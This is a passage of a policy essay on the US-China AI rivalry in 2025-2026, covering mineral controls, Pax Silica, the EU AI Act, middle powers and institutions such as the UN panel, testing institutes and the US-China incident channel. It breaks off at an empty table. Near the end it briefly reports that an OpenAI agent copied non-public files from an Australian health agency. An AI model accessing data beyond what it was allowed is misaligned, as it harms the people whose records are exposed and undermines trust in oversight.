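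American export controls on AI chips use the chokepoint effect, and China has learned to do the same with minerals. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after a sharp rise in American tariffs, it began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a car plant in Chicago for a week.

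China went much further in October 2025. It added five rare earths to its list and, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains, extended its controls for the first time to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same method for semiconductors. A product could need Chinese permission if rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Officials were to examine case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

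Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The controls had therefore won China concessions even though it never fully applied them. But China also depended on the United States, since it suspended the controls in return for access to American goods and customers.

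The truce has lasted, but its extensions are now shorter. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports now runs to 27 January. That suspension never covered American military users, and China still requires the export licences it introduced for seven rare earths in April 2025. A magnet buyer in Ohio can get supplies today but cannot safely sign a contract that runs to the summer.

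Threats of this kind weaken as countries repeat them, because customers look for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price. American chip controls have given Chinese companies a similar reason to buy from Huawei. This is a particular problem for a stabiliser, because other countries accept its central position only while they expect it to keep the system open. Each time it cuts someone off, it gives even friendly countries a reason to reduce their dependence on it.

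### Cutting dependence, and the price

Realists would say governments should have expected this. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states try either to control what they depend on or to depend on it less. On this view, a country that relies on a rival's minerals has given the rival the power to halt its factories, and should make what it needs at home or buy it from allies. The 2025 controls are good evidence for that argument, because they gave Beijing influence over American chip policy through materials that cost very little compared with the products they go into.

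Full self-sufficiency would be very expensive. The Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that if every region built its own complete chip supply chain, the up-front cost would be at least $1 trillion and chips would cost 35 to 65 percent more. That estimate may have been high, since the industry had an interest in keeping its markets open, but the AI boom has since made chip plants more expensive. In 2023, IMF economists estimated that splitting world trade into blocs would cost between 0.2 and about 7 percent of world output in the long run, depending on how complete the split was. Some countries could lose as much as 12 percent of their output if technology split as well.

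A country that cuts its own dependence may also lose influence over its former partner. If the United States stops selling chips to China and buying magnets from it, the two countries can no longer threaten to cut off those supplies, but they also have less reason to keep a truce. In an essay for CSIS, Lonergan and Jensen use the mineral dispute to argue for less coercion. They think Washington should secure supplies through economic partnerships rather than try to shape the AI market with trade restrictions, because restrictions invite retaliation.

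In March 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a middle position: Europe should "de-risk" its relations with China rather than decouple. The Group of Seven large democracies adopted the idea two months later. De-risking means cutting only the ties that a rival could use for serious harm, so trade in goods such as toys and furniture can continue. A government can identify the risky ties by asking how concentrated the supply is and how long a replacement would take. If a new gallium refinery takes three years to build and stocks last six months, a cutoff would leave industry without supply for two and a half years. Larger stocks or a second supplier could close that gap.

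Japan tried to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths after China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010. It invested in Lynas, an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Its dependence fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but this took more than a decade. The policy gave Japan some protection at a bearable price, though it did not make the country independent.

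The weakness of de-risking is that governments decide for themselves which risks count, so they can justify almost any subsidy or tariff by describing a war in which the product would matter. American imports from China fell by 29 percent in 2025, and China's share of all American imports has dropped from more than 20 percent before 2018 to 9.3 percent. That looks more like decoupling than a careful reduction in a few dangerous ties. But the figures overstate how far the two economies have separated, because some Chinese parts now reach the United States inside goods assembled in Vietnam or Mexico. The WTO found that wider fragmentation between political blocs had eased while the split between the United States and China accelerated.

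### Does trade restrain conflict?

Supporters of interdependence often argue that it makes war less likely, because both sides would lose their trade. Statistical studies give this some support. Bruce Russett and John Oneal, in *Triangulating Peace* (2001), found that pairs of countries with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. But Katherine Barbieri, in *The Liberal Illusion* (2002), measured trade ties differently and found that closely linked pairs had more disputes.

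Cause and effect are hard to separate, because companies avoid countries that seem likely to fight. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found that conflict reduced trade but that trade did not reduce conflict once they allowed for influence in both directions. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade did reduce conflict when the analysis properly accounted for countries' size and distance from each other. In 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that each country's trade with everyone else made it more likely, since a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them. Diversifying suppliers, the main tool of de-risking, could therefore slightly weaken trade's restraint on war.

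On balance, trade probably makes war somewhat less likely, but governments should not rely on it. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, the year before they went to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although the European Union was its biggest customer for gas. In both cases leaders either expected to keep more of their trade than they did or cared more about something else. The 2025 truce between the United States and China over minerals and chips shows that mutual dependence can end a trade dispute. It is much weaker evidence that dependence would prevent war in a crisis over Taiwan, because neither side was close to war in 2025 and Taiwan's status mattered to Beijing long before anyone made AI chips there.

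Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) gives the most useful account of why the record is so mixed. Copeland argues that leaders respond more to the trade they expect than to the trade they have now. A dependent country that expects its supplies to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose them may fight before it grows weaker. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941, and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. If Copeland is right, trade under a truce that both governments renew for two months at a time does less for peace than the same amount of trade under a commitment of several years.

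## What strategies are governments following?

A government's budget and laws are a better guide to its priorities than its published strategy. In July 2025 the United States and China published AI strategies three days apart, the first promising to win a race and the second promising cooperation for everyone's benefit. Since then the Trump administration has founded an international coalition of its own, despite its distrust of international bodies. China has tightened its controls on minerals and only partly suspended them, although it praises openness. The European Union has postponed part of the law that made it the leading regulator of AI.

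### The United States: winning and selling

On its website for the *AI Action Plan*, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Many would speed up research or the construction of data centres. Others are diplomatic, including selling American AI to allies and, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, countering adversaries in international bodies.

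On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose a complete package for foreign buyers, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The government can then use loans and guarantees to support the packages it selects. The programme is partly a response to Huawei, which already sells similar packages to governments.

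The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) names five core interests, one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward". The document combines primacy and restraint, two schools of thought that usually disagree. Its demand for the strongest military and the most advanced technology comes from primacy, while its reluctance to intervene abroad and its insistence that allies pay for their own defence are closer to restraint. It also rejects global domination as an American goal, which is in tension with a plan for global dominance in AI. Officials could reply that leading a market is different from ruling other states, but for a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American models, the difference depends on whether Washington exploits that dependence.

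When the plan appeared, Leicht pointed out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that American officials had not agreed on what winning would mean. If AI decides wars, a government should keep its best systems away from almost everyone. If AI is more like oil, the government should sell as much as it can. If AI is a way to build alliances, the government should sell only to buyers who keep their distance from its rival. Sixteen months later, the United States was doing all three, through its chip controls, the export programme and a coalition called Pax Silica.

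U.S. federal money for AI goes mainly to the military and to domestic industry. Allard and Blum, in *U.S. Foreign Policy*, put the Pentagon's AI budget for fiscal year 2026 at $13.4 billion, a little over 1 percent of all defence spending. The government has also bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Allard and Blum describe a bargain in which technology companies receive deregulation, public contracts and support abroad, and promise large domestic investments in return. They warn that the companies' interests could come before the government's.

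The Trump administration imposes few legal requirements on AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order rules out mandatory licensing and does not mention testing. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that ends government contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer can therefore lose federal business for repeatedly restricting the military's use of its model, but not for declining to give the government access before release.

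### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They agreed to cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including India and the European Union. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, explained its purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He wants the United States to win contests over innovation, market share and supply chains, and to make American-led systems "the global default".

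The original Pax Silica declaration is not binding. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics also find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and its membership inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing. Both are neighbours of the United States with large mining industries and close trade ties to it, so supply chains alone do not easily explain their absence.

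On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists ten signatories: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. News reports often mention nine governments, a count that leaves out the United States. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, such as chips, software and know-how that a hostile buyer could turn to military use, and infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules and proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

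Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed in San Francisco. They may not have had the chance, since the meeting was a retreat for founders. But the ten governments that signed can't secure the AI supply chain without them, because they are the hardest places in it to replace.

The declaration did not protect its signatories from American controls either. Singapore signed the day before the Commerce Department filed its rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. The rule can be consistent with the declaration, because a coalition against leaks should want to close them. But a government that joined hoping for easier access to American chips got an added licence requirement instead.

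Funding for Pax Silica is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, less than a fiftieth of the Pentagon's AI budget. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Tanner and colleagues trace the fund to money Congress provided under the CHIPS Act, which may be why Bureaucracy Times found no new appropriation. The first project is a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama, with grants of up to $50 million. The public listing gave the project's total funding as $0, which Bureaucracy Times says needs explaining but does not treat as proof that the money is missing.

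The coalition has met resistance in the Philippines, which joined in April 2026. The State Department plans a 16.2-square-kilometre economic zone there, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* describes as the initiative's first infrastructure project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it as the ten governments signed in San Francisco. Partner governments must supply land, electricity and political support, so these protests may matter as much to the plan as the missing appropriation.

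Pax Silica shows that an international institution can also be a tool of national advantage. Members share warnings, suppliers and investment, but they try to keep these benefits from outsiders, so the group does not provide a public good. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but exclusion is the group's purpose. The declaration could make its members safer from theft and coercion, but it would not have helped Australia, a founding member, learn of the Medicare breach sooner.

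### What Washington refuses

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Trump repeated the point on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, though reports differ over one word. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used notes from the White House press pool, he opposed any "robust regulation" that would control or stifle AI. Anadolu's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation.

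The difference matters because strict American laws would be robust but not globalist. "Globalist" fits better with Kratsios's remark and with the National Security Strategy, in which the administration opposes the "sovereignty-sapping incursions" of intrusive transnational organisations. Trump also said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. So he accepts that AI is risky but objects to letting an international body manage the risk.

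The administration still wants other countries to follow common standards, but hopes to spread them through sales and licences, as it did in Malaysia. This method is quick and lets the administration change its policy later. But it works only on countries that need American products, so it cannot impose standards on the Chinese laboratories whose accidents would worry Americans most.

### China: the plan and the money

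China's government released its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan gives the United Nations a central role, calls for helping poorer countries with data centres and training, and supports open-source communities and common technical standards. It also proposes that countries test AI systems for risks and share information about threats. It contains no deadlines, limits or inspections, so it binds China about as loosely as the Pax Silica declaration binds the United States.

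China spends mostly on self-sufficiency. In May 2024 its government and state banks set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. In January 2025 they added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. At the APEC summit, according to IANS, Xi Jinping offered $20 million for cooperation in fields that included digital technology, clean energy and small business, less than a two-thousandth of the chip fund. China also spends on cooperation in other ways, including the planned World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but far less than it put into the chip fund.

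Beijing also wants AI used throughout the economy, in line with Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent penetration of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan supports open-weight models by encouraging universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

Huawei sells data centres and chips abroad, but it has few chips to spare because Chinese laboratories are short of them. Foreign buyers also worry about how Washington will react. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later.

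China regulates its AI companies more strictly than the American federal government does. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models if the models could influence public opinion. The rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information. Official safety guidance from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, but companies are not required to follow it.

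### Is China's multilateral language sincere?

China has good reasons to mean much of what it says. It is behind in compute, so it gains from open research, common standards and any rule that slows the leader. Many governments also want what it offers. The organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi asked for joint American and Chinese work on AI security risks and said that people must keep control of the technology. If Beijing fears losing control of AI, it has as much reason as anyone to want others to be careful.

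China's conduct is also consistent with a bid for influence. China would have a strong say in the staff and agenda of an organisation based in Shanghai. The plan's emphasis on national sovereignty protects Chinese censorship from foreign criticism. Leicht suggests that China's cheap open models may be an attempt to take market share from American companies. He adds that China cannot realistically restrict its AI exports while it is behind in both chips and models, so it gives up little by being open for now.

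China does lead in rare earths and gallium, and its restrictions on them support this second reading. China also keeps its freedom of action in military matters. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for the responsible military use of AI, but China did not. Some Chinese companies are also less open than their reputation suggests. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, without releasing the weights.

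The two readings are compatible, since a government can want both safer AI and more influence over the rules. Foreign governments can usefully ask what China would still support if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Sharing its models after overtaking the United States or letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory would be good evidence of sincerity. China has done neither, but the United States has not offered inspections either, so nobody has tested how Beijing would respond to a serious proposal.

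### The European Union: later rules and more chips

The EU has made the firmest legal commitments of the three. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for others according to their risk. Suppliers and users face the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus law has delayed them to December 2027. The act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 as planned.

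The EU has relaxed its timetable for ordinary businesses, but the delay does not affect the separate duties of frontier developers, which began in August 2025. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and offers it in the EU must normally test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Most models this capable come from outside the EU. Breaking these rules can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The United States has no comparable federal law.

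Officials defended the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. They also wanted to make European firms more competitive, and both motives probably played a part. The act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states insisted on keeping control of those decisions.

The EU is also trying to build its own capacity. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, of which private investors had pledged €150 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The chips would be American, at least at first, so Europe would depend on Washington to equip its own gigafactories.

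Perhaps for that reason, the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the declaration as a source of business opportunities and secure supplies. Less than two weeks later, at the Geneva dialogue, the EU's representative asked for an independent scientific basis for AI policy and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU supports common rules more than either great power does, but it does not want to lose its supply of chips while it waits for those rules.

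### Countries with no lead to protect

A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not build leading frontier models at scale. Examples include Canada, Britain, Japan, India and most EU members. Shared rules are worth more to middle powers than to the countries leading in AI, because middle powers give up less by accepting them.

Suppose a rule required every developer to test new frontier models for a month before using them. Each country would gain 5 from the damage the tests prevented, but a country with frontier developers would lose 7 from the delay. The United States would therefore lose 2 overall, while Canada, which has no lead to protect, would gain 5. Canadian businesses would wait a month longer for American models, but Canada should still want the rule unless it lost more than 5 from that wait.

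Twenty countries in Canada's position would together gain 100 from the rule. Everyone would be better off if they paid the United States 3 to accept it, but each would rather let the others pay. The twenty also couldn't achieve much by adopting the rule among themselves, because they have no frontier developers to bind. Jurisdictions with very large markets are the main exception, which is why the EU can set conditions for American companies and a smaller country usually can't.

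Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for common rules at the APEC summit on 18 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he described the absence of global governance as "an enormous risk". He proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Canada and China also agreed to cooperate more closely on AI governance, but Canada's account of the meeting named no organisation or timetable.

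Carney's choice to start with sharing lessons from accidents is sensible because this need not count as regulation, so Washington could take part without contradicting Trump. In June, leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, had already discussed sharing information about incidents. Monitoring is harder because someone has to run it and developers have to give them access. Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and could take up the question there. But in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China and the EU signed.

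Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, doubt that middle powers can do much to shape AI's development. By their figures, the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers and control most of its compute. Other countries risk suffering crime, unemployment and military threats from AI without sharing in its benefits. Winter-Levy and Leicht think these countries should first secure access to frontier AI, which they could do by siding with one great power, dealing with both, or building their own.

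They give Britain as an example of siding with a great power. Britain has sought closer ties with the American AI industry, but in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal over a dispute about British food safety standards. A country that relies on a single patron has few ways to respond to such pressure. Cameron Kerry, who wrote the summit briefing with Tanner and colleagues, argued in July 2026 that the administration had also damaged its hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models.

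Some countries deal with both the United States and China, a strategy Winter-Levy and Leicht call hedging, so that they can play suppliers against each other. Malaysia has courted investment from both, which worked well while both were willing to sell without asking much about other customers. Hedging is becoming harder now that Malaysian data centres have to follow American chip rules, and the country's brief interest in Huawei's chips suggests how little room it has to manoeuvre. Hedging may be easier to sustain in software, because a company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips and switch to another model later.

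A government can download an open-weight model and keep it, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were close behind the American ones. This weakens Winter-Levy and Leicht's argument that nobody can stockpile AI as they would oil, since a user depends on access to someone else's data centre. If the United States and China both cut a country off, its downloaded model would keep working. But the model would gradually fall behind newer ones and the chips would eventually need replacing, so the stockpile would give the country some time rather than independence.

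Almost no middle power can build a frontier model alone. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both companies' models trail the leading ones. South Korea has gone further than most. Its government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, and Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. But Amazon alone spent about fourteen times that budget on AI infrastructure in 2025.

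Pooling compute can help, because a large training run needs many chips in one place. Ten countries with 10,000 chips each can serve their own hospitals and universities, but they would need to put all 100,000 together to train a much larger model. The EU and member governments already share supercomputers through EuroHPC, dividing the cost and the computing time. Sharing a frontier model would be harder. Researchers can take turns on a supercomputer, but governments would have to agree on where to put the chips, who may use the finished model and who may block its release. They would still need American export licences if they bought Nvidia chips.

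Winter-Levy and Leicht advise middle powers to supply something the great powers need continuously. ASML gives the Netherlands this kind of leverage, because chip plants need its maintenance and expertise as well as its machines. A store of training data is less useful, because the seller may lose that leverage once the buyer has a copy. Germany's precision engineering and Japan's robotics could become more valuable as companies try to use AI in factories. Winter-Levy and Leicht also urge Washington to stop using access to AI as a threat in unrelated disputes, because allies will contribute more if they expect the access to last.

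Their advice is mostly about getting access, but middle powers could use the same leverage to get rules. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together supply the machines, materials and memory that every leading chip needs, and could ask for a system of incident reports in return for cooperating on export controls. But they would have to choose, because a government that uses its leverage to secure more chips this year may have none left when it wants the United States or China to accept an inspection. The table suggests that most have so far chosen to secure chips.

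| Government | Spending on its own advantage | Commitments to shared rules | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion for military AI in fiscal year 2026; a stake in Intel; loans and guarantees for AI exports | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, with $250 million announced | Global regulation of AI; mandatory licensing of models |
| China | 344 billion yuan for chips; 60 billion yuan for AI companies | A non-binding action plan; $20 million for APEC cooperation in several fields | The 2024 blueprint on military AI; a permanent end to its mineral controls |
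| European Union | A €20 billion fund for gigafactories, part of a €200 billion target that is mostly private money | Binding duties for frontier developers that sell in the EU; Pax Silica | Common rules for military AI under the AI Act; high-risk duties before December 2027 |
| Britain | Infrastructure deals with American AI companies | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration; a plan to pursue common standards at the G20 | The 2025 Paris declaration |
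| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026; more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for the country | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Complete reliance on foreign models |
| Canada | Support for domestic compute and AI companies | A proposal for common monitoring and shared lessons from incidents | Exclusive reliance on the United States |

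## Which international AI institutions exist, and could they check compliance?

Most governments have put more effort into securing chips than into agreeing on rules, but they already have some institutions to build on. Since 2023 they have set up a UN scientific panel, a series of summits, a network of testing institutes, a human-rights treaty and an organisation in Shanghai. The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these arrangements lets an outsider enter a data centre and check what its owner is training.

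### A UN panel and four summits

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years as individuals rather than delegates. They write a yearly summary of existing research, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They can't demand data from companies, so they know only what developers choose to publish about unreleased models. Military AI is outside their remit.

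The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, which gives small countries a hearing they rarely get elsewhere. But the dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs that nobody has to act on.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. The meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model, but no outside body audits their compliance.

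Later summits involved more countries but required less of them. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and open models. In New Delhi a year later, nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. The United States and China both signed, perhaps because it committed them to little. The summits have no permanent staff and each host sets the agenda, so safety can get less attention when a host has other priorities. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in 2027.

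### Testing institutes and technical standards

Government testing institutes come closest to looking inside frontier models. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of them. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. China has its own AI safety association but doesn't belong to the network.

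Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million. Together, their budgets equal roughly a thousandth of what Amazon spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Both depend largely on developers agreeing to pre-release testing of their models.

The network had run three joint testing exercises by mid-2025, the last on AI agents. In the first, the institutes found that small differences in how they set up a test could change a model's score. If a treaty relied on test results, two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed, so inspectors would need agreed testing procedures.

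The main bodies for formal standards are the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their best-known AI standard, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risks, but not that a given model is safe. The OECD publishes AI principles and runs a voluntary scheme in which developers describe their safety practices. It also collects AI incidents from news reports, so it could not have recorded the Medicare breach before journalists did.

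### A European treaty and an organisation in Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan signed later. The treaty requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by giving people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. It binds only countries that ratify it. They must report on their compliance to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports but cannot impose fines. Governments may exempt national security activities, and may either apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way.

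China has put its effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to establish on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

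The organisation had grown to 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reports, and the organisation is not yet fully operational. Its stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI. China expects it to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries, which makes it more like a development agency than an inspectorate.

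WAICO could still affect the balance between the great powers. Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members, are also among the five countries for which Washington now requires licences for advanced chips. They may come to depend on American permission for their hardware while Chinese partners train their engineers. If WAICO and the American-led network each develop their own safety tests, a country that belongs to only one will have little reason to trust results from the other.

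### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two governments discussed AI again, alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during economic consultations in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for a channel for communicating about incidents at those meetings.

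The summit produced a dialogue and a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and claimed that both sides had agreed on the term, according to Berkowitz. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, but it could cause trouble if one side later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

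ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This could prove as useful as the AI channel, because a naval captain who encounters a stray drone will want to contact the other navy rather than a finance ministry. Neither government treats these arrangements as a substitute for its wider policy. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance.

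The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next exchange was due that month, but two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a separate date for it.

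Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, but the second might exclude an individual missile strike.

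Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The word "involved" needs explaining most. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets a day, and officers working in shifts, one at a time around the clock, approve each one. The officer on duty has 86 seconds to approve each target, which is hardly enough time to question the intelligence behind it. Inspectors would find the rule almost impossible to check, because an army could show them a system that waits for approval and change the software after they left.

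The agreement still has some value because it extends the idea behind the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons and gives officers on both sides an argument against handing over more decisions to machines. The United States and China had also stayed out of a broader effort in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain endorsed the final declaration.

The incident channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes found that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. If an American company's agent copied non-public files from a Chinese health agency, as OpenAI's did in Australia, officials in Washington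 could report it only if the company told them, and they would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That would be an obvious occasion to name contact officers and agree on a threshold, but trade may take up most of the time. According to AsiaOne, the leaders will probably discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the trade truce. The AI channel came out of the same negotiations as the truce, so it could suffer if the truce ends.

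### The missing functions

The institutions do far more talking and studying than checking:

| Function | Who performs it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
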